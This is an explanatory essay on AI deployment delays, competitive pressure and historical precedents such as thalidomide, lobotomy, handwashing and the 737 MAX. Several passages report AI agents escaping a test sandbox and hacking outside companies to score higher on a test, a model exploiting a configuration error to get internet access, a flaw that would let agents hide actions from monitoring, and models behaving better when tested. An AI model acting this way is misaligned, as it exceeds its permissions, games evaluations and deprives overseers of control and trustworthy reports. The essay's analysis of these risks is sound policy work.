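Waiting usually reduces the number of people at risk, even if others deploy anyway. If one hospital uses an untested program because the hospital across town is about to, two groups of patients will be at risk instead of one. Waiting can be pointless only when the harm will happen once, whoever causes it, as when several laboratories are about to publish the same recipe for a poison.

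Even then, the argument holds only if the others really are about to act, just as soon and no more carefully, and if joining in would not make them hurry. Anyone who relies on it should also be willing to support an agreement that would stop everyone, because otherwise they are helping to create the situation they complain about.

Some philosophers think this is still not enough. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take it and make faster progress. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. At the least, the fact that a competitor would do the same thing does not by itself justify doing it.

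### The Hugging Face incident

Companies building the most capable general AI models, often called frontier models, faced all of these questions in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they got out of a locked test environment and onto the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The two were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs.

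Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The calculation also assumes that the study itself is safe, which was not true in this incident. OpenAI was testing these agents, which it had not released to the public, and the test caused the harm. Postponing the release would not have protected Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. For systems like these, waiting has to mean postponing some training and testing as well as the release.

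According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the July incident. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing them.

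This is close to the kind of delay the calculation supports, because OpenAI had a question to answer, a way to answer it, and a point at which to resume. It did not find every weakness. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found others, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

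OpenAI also held back a finished model. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The delay to the product line was short, with Astra 6.2 released by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei's September essay is mainly about delay across the whole frontier. He wants companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He says this pacing does not mean halting training.

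He also explains why he has changed his mind since 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Today's models do show these problems, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In the economists' terms, there was uncertainty in 2023 and perhaps a danger of irreversible loss, but waiting would have taught researchers little then, whereas it could teach them much more now.

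Putting numbers on the choice is much harder. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company and its customers 5 billion dollars, and the disaster Amodei describes would cost 300 billion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 1.7 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work at one company. If the disaster would also kill many people, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay.

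People disagree greatly about how likely that is. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump said people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". Past alarms about technology partly support both sides, and no test record can settle the disagreement.

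Gardiner's conditions are more useful here than they were for the scan reader. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and the worst outcomes are unacceptable. People dispute whether those outcomes are realistic, though the July incident makes some loss of control harder to dismiss. The remaining condition is that we care little about the gains from going faster, and whether we do depends on the length of the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a six-week delay would preserve almost all of that benefit, but many people would die because of a twenty-year delay. The conditions support a short delay with a purpose much better than an indefinite halt.

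### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This makes "others will do it anyway" part of the company's policy. It also means that the promise no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks.

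In November Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company says no incident prompted the delay. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

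The delay doesn't cover smaller experiments, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety falls short by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The possible extension makes the delay a better test of the company's intentions than a fixed six weeks would be, provided that outsiders can find out what standard the company has set for progress.

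Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. The objection is fair, because a promise to stop on certain evidence means little until someone says what the evidence would be and who would look for it. thezvi also reports that the evaluators have not yet had the full employee-like access that the companies promised.

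*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks why the industry should set the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead might well benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. This is a reason to let someone else write the rules, though it doesn't show that the rules are bad.

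### Does it help if only one company slows down?

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

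In a made-up example, two companies split profits of 100 equally unless only one of them races, in which case it takes 80. Each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both of them 200.

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

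If B races, A gets a payoff of 10 by racing too and nothing by slowing down. But A's racing also raises the chance of an accident from 10% to 20%, and most of the harm may fall on other people. So "B will race anyway" explains why A would rather race, but it doesn't show that A does no harm.

Amodei answers that a careful company can lead others to copy its safety practices, and that it has more influence if it is ahead. In the example, A might then reduce the risk from B by more than the risk A itself adds. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and how the two effects balance is an open question.

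Governments make the same argument about countries. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Trump gave a similar reason for declining to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this claim. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, but much of their progress comes from following American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. Without that work to follow, they might be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

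These estimates rest on thin evidence, and the gap seems smallest in software engineering, the skill that matters most for hacking and for building better AI. But they are enough to show that Bessent's claim doesn't hold for every delay. Even if Chinese companies kept working at full speed, six weeks would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead. A long halt by the US alone could use up all of it.

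American companies kept releasing models while others waited. Google released Gemini Neon in November, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This is some evidence that others will go ahead, but it supports adopting common rules more than it supports giving up on delay.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. The same day, Amodei called for a federal law requiring testing and limiting the speed of development.

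Governments have so far agreed to less. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no specifics. In CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House says that six companies that signed a voluntary accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments would not require a company to wait.

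If a company cites its rivals as a reason to deploy, it is fair to ask what it has done to get rules that would bind them too. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI could not fully rely on the argument about rivals in those states, because it would have opposed rules that would have applied to them as well.

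## What do earlier technologies adopted without understanding show?

Those who would deploy AI before understanding it cite ether and vaccines as historical precedents, while those who would wait cite thalidomide and leaded petrol. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI's creators do not understand how it works, and that this is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which would leave both sides with little history to cite.

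Amodei's claim is false if it covers all technology. Bakers and brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked. But nobody designed yeast or lithium; people came across them and noticed what they did. If he means only machines, the claim is much closer to the truth, because somebody usually chose each part of a machine for a reason. The builders of early steam engines had no theory of heat, but they could follow every step from the boiler to the piston.

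AI falls between the two, because engineers design the training but not the mechanism it produces. Amodei describes such systems as grown, like a plant, more than built. He also concedes in a footnote that people understand many things only in principle, such as economies and snowflakes. The nearest precedent is probably selective breeding. Farmers shaped wheat and dogs long before anyone knew about genes. But they had many generations to notice a dangerous dog, whereas an AI company can produce a new model in months.

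### Ether and smallpox vaccination

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from his neck. Surgeons in London were using ether within ten weeks. Nobody knew how it worked, and researchers still disagree about how anaesthetics make people unconscious. This mattered little, because the alternative was to operate on someone who was awake, and a surgeon could soon see whether a patient given ether slept and whether he woke up.

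Chloroform shows the limits of that kind of evidence. Doctors adopted it just as quickly in November 1847, and in January 1848 a 15-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died under it while having a toenail removed. Surveys in the 1890s put the death rate at around one in 2,500, several times the rate for ether. At that rate, a surgeon who had given chloroform to 300 patients had nearly a 90% chance of never having seen a death, so it took large numbers of cases to show that ether was safer.

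Smallpox vaccination began with even less evidence. In May 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner put matter from a cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Seven weeks later he deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. No ethics committee would allow this today, and one case is weak evidence. But Jenner had directly tested whether vaccination prevented smallpox, and other doctors repeated the test on many more people. The alternatives were also dangerous. The older method, which used smallpox itself, killed one or two people in every 100, and smallpox killed perhaps a quarter of those who caught it. Doctors had been vaccinating people for about a century when scientists first identified viruses in the 1890s. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

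Ignorance of the mechanism still led to harm. Doctors often passed the vaccine from one child's arm to the next, and in 1861 this gave syphilis to dozens of children in the Italian town of Rivalta. Doctors who knew what causes infections would have been more likely to see the danger.

### Thalidomide in two countries

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, often for morning sickness, and it left more than 10,000 babies with malformed limbs or other damage. Many of the babies died. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the malformations.

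US regulators approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers first identified the protein through which the drug does much of its damage to fetuses in 2010. Doctors could use it before then because they knew who must not take it.

The main thing missing in 1957 was testing on the right people. Grünenthal had not tested thalidomide on pregnant animals, although some companies already ran such tests on their own drugs, and nobody had followed the first pregnancies. Even animal tests could have misled, because rats tolerate thalidomide much better than rabbits do. The will to act was also missing, since the company kept promoting the drug after doctors began reporting nerve damage in adults in 1959.

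In the United States, the thalidomide application reached Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, in September 1960. The law gave the agency 60 days to object, and she kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British journal about the nerve damage. She had studied drugs in pregnant rabbits during the war and knew that an embryo may not cope with a drug as an adult does, so she asked the company to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company never did, and it withdrew the application in March 1962.

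The United States had 17 known cases, mostly from tablets the company had given doctors for trials. West Germany, with less than a third of the population, had several thousand. Kelsey used some general knowledge of how drugs act to decide which test was missing, and waited for that test without insisting on a full account of how the drug worked. Her delay did some harm, since the older sedatives that Americans took in the meantime were far more dangerous in an overdose, but much less than it prevented.

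### Lobotomy and leaded petrol

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz justified lobotomy with the theory that mentally ill people had fixed ideas because certain connections in the front of the brain had become too rigid, and that cutting them would free the patient. In 1936 he reported that of his first 20 patients, seven had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged. He based these judgments mostly on a few weeks' observation and had no comparison group.

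Surgeons operated on about 40,000 people in the United States alone. Some patients died, and many others became passive, childlike or unable to look after themselves. Moniz shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine for the discovery. The Soviet Union banned the operation in 1950, but American doctors largely gave it up only after the first effective drug for psychosis arrived in 1954.

Doctors adopted lobotomy without knowing its true mechanism or testing it properly. They often counted an operation as a success if the patient became quieter or could leave hospital. Comparing similar patients with and without the operation, and checking years later how they were living, would have exposed the damage without any theory of the brain. Moniz's theory probably made things worse by making such a trial seem less necessary.

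The danger of leaded petrol was foreseeable, because people have known since Roman times that lead is poisonous. In the 1920s, engineers found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Five workers making the compound died at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies by outside experts, many specialists warned of the health danger at a US hearing in 1925. An alcohol additive that worked equally well was available, and experts judged it to be cleaner. The US still chose lead, and the rest of the world followed.

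For decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. Companies described the lead in people's bodies as normal, but in the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that it was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Once countries began to phase out leaded petrol, the level in children's blood fell quickly. A better account of what lead does in the brain would have strengthened the case against it, but the warnings of 1925 already justified choosing the alcohol. The will to act on them was missing, and so were independent tests of ordinary people's blood.

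### Handwashing in Vienna

The Vienna General Hospital trained medical students in its first maternity clinic and midwives in its second. In 1846 childbed fever killed 11.4% of the mothers in the first clinic (459 of 4,010) and 2.8% in the second (105 of 3,754). Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, was trying to find out why the rates differed.

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. His disease looked like childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who came to the maternity ward from the morgue, were carrying matter from the corpses on their hands. From mid-May he made them wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. The table gives the first clinic's figures.

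| Month | Death rate in 1846 | Deaths and births in 1847 | Death rate in 1847 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 13.4% | 10 of 311 | 3.2% |
| February | 18.1% | 6 of 312 | 1.9% |
| March | 15.4% | 11 of 305 | 3.6% |
| April | 19.0% | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| May (washing begins) | 13.4% | 36 of 294 | 12.2% |
| June | 10.2% | 6 of 268 | 2.2% |
| July | 13.1% | 3 of 250 | 1.2% |
| August | 18.1% | 5 of 264 | 1.9% |
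| September | 14.4% | 12 of 262 | 4.6% |
| October | 15.0% | 11 of 278 | 4.0% |
| November | 10.8% | 11 of 246 | 4.5% |
| December | 5.4% | 8 of 273 | 2.9% |

A sceptic could doubt that washing caused the large fall from April to June, because the rate was just as low from January to March, before anyone washed. Semmelweis's explanation was that the doctor standing in for him in those months rarely went to the morgue, and the students followed his example. Semmelweis came back on 20 March and dissected corpses almost every morning before he examined the women, and he later wrote that only God knew how many had died because of him.

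A fairer comparison uses the same months in both years. From June to December, 224 of 1,854 mothers died in 1846, and 56 of 1,841 in 1847. In 1848, the first full year of washing, the death rate was 1.3%, the same as in the midwives' clinic.

Many doctors still rejected the idea, partly because Semmelweis couldn't say what the matter on the hands was or how it caused the disease. They also had reasons unrelated to the mechanism. He did not publish a full account until 1861, he insulted his critics, and accepting his conclusion meant admitting that doctors had been killing their patients. The hospital let his contract lapse in March 1849. Over the next ten years, about 970 more mothers died in the first clinic than would have died at the 1848 rate. This is only a rough measure of the harm done by rejecting his idea, because it uses a single good year as the baseline and the death rate in the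 midwives' clinic also rose over the same period.

Semmelweis had a good test, so in this case the harm came from demanding a mechanism. He also had part of a mechanism. He wrongly blamed decaying matter, when the real cause was bacteria, but he knew what to try because he had correctly worked out that his colleagues' hands spread the disease.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers understood the system that brought down two of the company's airliners. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the airflow. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

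Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, out of the pilots' manual. It had assumed that a crew would recognise a fault in the software and respond within about four seconds, although in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. No one had run a realistic test on ordinary airline crews with several alarms sounding at once. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

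In this year's debate about slowing AI down, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the MAX as evidence that self-regulation fails under competitive pressure, because Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus. The article also gives a more hopeful precedent, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different species. But the biologists were scientific rivals, and the article notes that commercial rivals seldom hold back.

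### What would have prevented the disasters?

Five of these cases went badly, counting the rejection of handwashing. The table gives a judgement on what might have prevented each.

| Disaster | Knowing the mechanism | Tests on the right people | Acting on known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide | Yes, but it took until 2010 | Yes | Would have shortened it |
| Lobotomy | Yes, in place of a false theory | Yes | Would have shortened it |
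| Leaded petrol | No, people knew lead was a poison | Would have shortened it | Yes |
| Rejection of handwashing | Probably | No, the results were already there | Yes |
| 737 MAX | No, the designers knew it | Yes | Yes, after the first crash |

Understanding the mechanism would probably have helped in three of the five cases. Better tests, or acting on what people already knew, would have helped in all five, and both were possible at the time. Researchers didn't find thalidomide's mechanism until half a century later, but a test on pregnant rabbits would have taken months.

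This result looks stronger in hindsight than it should, because the right test is easy to name once we know the answer. In the 1950s many experts believed that the placenta protected an unborn child from most poisons. Doctors in Minamata, Japan, where the chemical company Chisso had released methylmercury into the bay, believed this too, so they at first overlooked the harm to unborn children. If they had known just one fact about the mechanism, that methylmercury crosses the placenta, they would have known to examine children exposed before birth.

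### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency has tried to draw lessons from cases like these. The first volume of its study, published in 2001, described 14 hazards, including asbestos, damage to the ozone layer and mad cow disease. In most of them, someone raised the alarm early and governments were slow to respond. For example, British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

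The 2001 volume drew twelve lessons, including looking for blind spots, monitoring health over the long term, comparing alternatives and keeping regulators independent of the industries they oversee. None requires a complete explanation before use. The last is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern, which means that regulators should not wait to fully understand a danger either.

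The 2013 volume added cases such as leaded petrol and Minamata. The European Environment Agency concludes from nine chapters on health hazards that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses were often slow or obstructive. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode found that in virtually all the cases they reviewed, industries thought it profitable to carry on. This supports the view that the will to act is often what is missing.

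Regulators can also act on warnings that turn out to be wrong, and a book about ignored warnings may leave those cases out. The 2001 volume had none. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency looked for some but found none strong enough to include. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

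Four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and reached 40 million people before it was clear that no epidemic was coming.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- For years it was reluctant to allow companies to irradiate food to kill germs.

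About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

Only the irradiated food case involved holding a technology back. With swine flu, the precaution was itself a hurried medical programme, which caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Some officials thought this would be too slow if the disease returned, but storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm.

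### Choosing the cases

The count of four in 88 depends heavily on the definition. In a comment on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of much environmental regulation, objects that the count includes only alarms that a regulator acted on. This excludes the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which led parents to leave their children unvaccinated. The group wrongly says that the agency treats the vaccine's safety as an open question, when Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link with autism. But its main objection is sound, because a false alarm can do harm without any change in the law.

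The definition is also lopsided, because it is harder to show that something is harmless than that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. They found roughly 29 real dangers (a third of the 88 cases) and four false alarms. If regulators had acted in all of the unsettled cases, and all of those risks proved imaginary, there would be about 33 false alarms. Most of the 88 cases also came from a few books by critics of regulation, so the count is a useful test of those critics' complaints, but it can't show how often precaution in general is a mistake.

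The case studies of real harm have a similar problem. The agency chose its topics with the help of advisers and asked people with long involvement in each subject to write about it. Suppose that 1,000 technologies attract an early warning and 100 of them prove dangerous. If an editor picks 14 of those 100, every chapter will be about a warning that was right, and a reader may conclude that early warnings usually are, even though nine out of ten in this example are wrong.

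Research on regulation shows how much the choice of cases can matter. The political scientist David Vogel studied prominent risks and concluded that Europe had become more cautious than the United States since about 1990. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 in the published literature. It found no significant difference over the whole period, and only some evidence of a modest shift towards greater relative precaution in Europe. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 5% of the 100 risks showed the reversal Vogel described. Both sides agree that their conclusions differ mainly because they chose their cases differently.

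Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of technologies that people adopted without understanding them. Doing so would be hard. Hammitt's team took about a year just to compile a list of risks, and that list included only risks that someone had thought worth writing about.

### What an argument from precedent needs

Past cases can show how often something happens only if they are a fair sample. Ether, thalidomide and the other cases are famous because they went very well or very badly, so they can't show that opaque technologies usually turn out well, or that three in five disasters stem from not understanding how a technology works. But one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cases. Ether refutes the claim that it is always wrong to use what nobody understands, and the 737 MAX refutes the claim that a technology is safe once its designers understand it.

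A comparison with an earlier technology also holds only if whatever explains the old result is present in the new case. Ether was a reasonable risk because its effects appeared at once, usually wore off, and fell on the person who stood to benefit. The scan reader shares only the last of these features. A cancer it misses may stay hidden for a year or more. In that respect the scan reader is more like thalidomide, whose harm appeared months after the mother took it. A hospital that cites ether to justify using the scan reader has to explain how it will find the missed cancers.

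The third requirement is a way to weigh cases that point in different directions. It makes more sense to compare rules for adopting technology by how each would have handled all the cases than to add up the lives saved and lost. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, so in a simple total vaccination would outweigh every disaster on the list and seem to justify almost any gamble, even though nobody had to accept thalidomide to get vaccination.

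A rule that people must understand a technology's mechanism before using it would have stopped thalidomide and lobotomy. It would also have delayed vaccination by about a century and ether by even longer, and it would still have let the 737 MAX fly. A rule that people may use whatever seems to work would have allowed everything. A third rule would require people to test a technology for the outcome that matters, on the people it will affect, and to stop using it when harm appears. This rule would have allowed ether, vaccination and handwashing, and could have prevented or cut short all the others. It works best of the three, but only if people think of the right test in time.

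### Where AI is different

Even the best rule from these cases may not apply to AI, because AI systems have features that most of the earlier technologies lacked.

Thalidomide spread over four years, so Kelsey could read about its side effects in Europe before she had to decide whether to approve it. If every country had begun selling it on the same day, she would have had no such reports. An update to a widely used AI system can reach all its users within hours, before any early users can discover problems and warn the rest. A deployer can restore some of this protection by releasing an update in stages.

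AI systems also change often, unlike drugs, so the 737 MAX is a better comparison than ether. Boeing presented it as another version of an aeroplane that had been flying since 1967, and told airlines that pilots of the older version needed no simulator training. The earlier 737s had a good record, but that record was little evidence about MCAS, flight-control software that they did not have. However, AI companies can often go back to an earlier version of a model in a day, whereas the MAX was grounded for 20 months.

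The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest for language models that can recognise tests. Unlike ether or a vaccine, they may behave better when they are being tested. Amodei likens talking to a model to find out whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but you can't rely on it. The rule of testing the right people therefore needs more support for these models than it did for thalidomide.

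At least one earlier technology behaved better in tests than in use. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had found the difference by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Similar checks on AI systems in use would catch some of the same behaviour, if the first failures are small enough to survive. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception on purpose, so investigators could find it in the code and question them about it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which would leave investigators with no such engineer to question.

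## Is being on "the right side of history" a reason for caution?

Arguments from precedent are based on earlier technologies. People who appeal to the right side of history instead consider how future generations will judge today's technologies, and treat that judgment as a reason to act in a certain way now.

Politicians with very different views have appealed to history. Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors in 1956 that history was on the Soviet side, and Barack Obama said in 2015 that the United States would defeat Islamic State because it was "on the right side of history". In the debate about AI, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in January 2025 whether the company would publish its models' parameters so that anyone could run them. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about this. OpenAI had defended its secrecy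 partly as a safety measure, so he was using the phrase against caution.

The argument for caution has the premises below, which are a reconstruction and not a quotation from any one author:

1. Later generations will know more than we do about opaque AI systems and what came of them.
2. They will condemn the people who deployed systems that nobody understood.
3. Because they will know more, their verdict is a guide to what is right.
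4. So we should not deploy such systems until somebody understands them.

The third premise can mean several things, as Altman's remark shows. He made it 11 days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. He may have meant that open models were winning, that opinion among developers had long been moving towards openness, or only that OpenAI had made a mistake that people would come to recognise.

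### Does winning make a cause right?

Some people who appeal to history seem to think that a cause is right because it is going to win. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, Karl Popper (1945) called this view moral futurism. His main target was the Marxist belief that capitalism was certain to collapse and that people should therefore side with whatever would replace it.

Popper compares the moral futurist with someone who believes that might is right. That person can't criticise today's rulers, because whatever they do sets the standard. The futurist believes that "coming might is right", and so can't criticise tomorrow's rulers. Popper thinks neither position is much better than the other. If the futurist calls the believer in present might a coward for siding with the powerful, the believer can call the futurist a coward for siding with people who are about to become powerful.

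He adds that futurists forget "that the present is the future of the past". A futurist in 1926 would have had to accept whatever prevailed in 2026 as right. Hospitals, banks and governments now use AI systems that nobody fully understands, so that futurist would have to call this practice right. If people have turned against it by 2126, a futurist in 2026 would have to call the same practice wrong, which contradicts the first judgment.

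Suppose a company releases a badly tested system that gradually gains control of the news and the schools, and a century later the system has taught everyone to be grateful to the company. If later approval made an action right, the company would have been right to release the system, which supporters of caution could hardly accept.

Popper argues that when people say history will be our judge, they mean "that success will judge." But success may not last. Lobotomy was considered a success in 1949, when its inventor received a Nobel Prize, but not 50 years later. Predicting success can also help bring it about, as Popper says of Marx's prophecies, so the prediction proves little if it comes true. For example, if every AI company believes that its rivals will inevitably build a dangerous system, each has a reason to build it first.

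This is a good objection to the view that winning makes a cause right, but not to the view that opinion over time is evidence of what was right all along.

### Opinions that converge

In *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence*, Adam Green (2018) accepts that people often use the phrase as mere rhetoric. But he thinks it can also point to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's own evidence or judgement is. For example, a radiologist who considers a scan normal might learn that four colleagues each saw a tumour in it. This gives her a reason to doubt her reading, even though she has learned nothing new about the scan itself.

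Green models the appeal to history as a series of imagined elections in which people at different times vote on the same question. If the votes converge on one answer, and the best explanation of this is that the answer is true, someone who still disagrees has a reason to reconsider.

Slavery is a convincing example. In 1750 it was legal across much of the world. Britain passed a law in 1833 to abolish it in most of its empire, the United States abolished it in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights condemned it in 1948. People of different countries and religions came to the same conclusion, often against their own interests, and very few have changed their minds since.

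Convergence alone isn't enough to show that a view is right, though. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law for compulsory sterilisation of people it considered unfit, and by the early 1930s about 30 US states had one. Many supporters were scientists and reformers who thought they were ahead of their time. Votes from 1900 to 1930 would have shown opinion converging on a terrible answer. Fashion and deference to the same few experts explain that trend much better than truth does, and the people who were sterilised had little say in it.

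Copying can make a majority much less reliable. Suppose 101 people vote on a question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one newspaper that has a 60% chance of being right, the majority also has only a 60% chance of being right.

The table applies these points to slavery and to AI.

| What makes a run of votes good evidence | Slavery | Caution about opaque AI |
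| --- | --- | --- |
| It lasts for generations | About two centuries | A few years |
| The question stays the same | Whether one person may own another | The systems change every few months |
| The voters know the relevant facts | Former slaves and sailors described what they had seen | Few people know the error rates of the systems that affect them |
| They judge independently | Opponents came from many countries and faiths | Many people rely on the same news stories and experts |
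| Truth explains the trend better than interest or fashion | Many people gave up money or safety | Fear for jobs and company advertising both affect opinion |

Opinion polls provide little evidence of where opinion on opaque AI is heading. The Pew Research Center has been asking Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Most of the increase came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then the increase stopped. Even a steady trend would be weak evidence of concern about opacity, because people may worry about AI for many other reasons.

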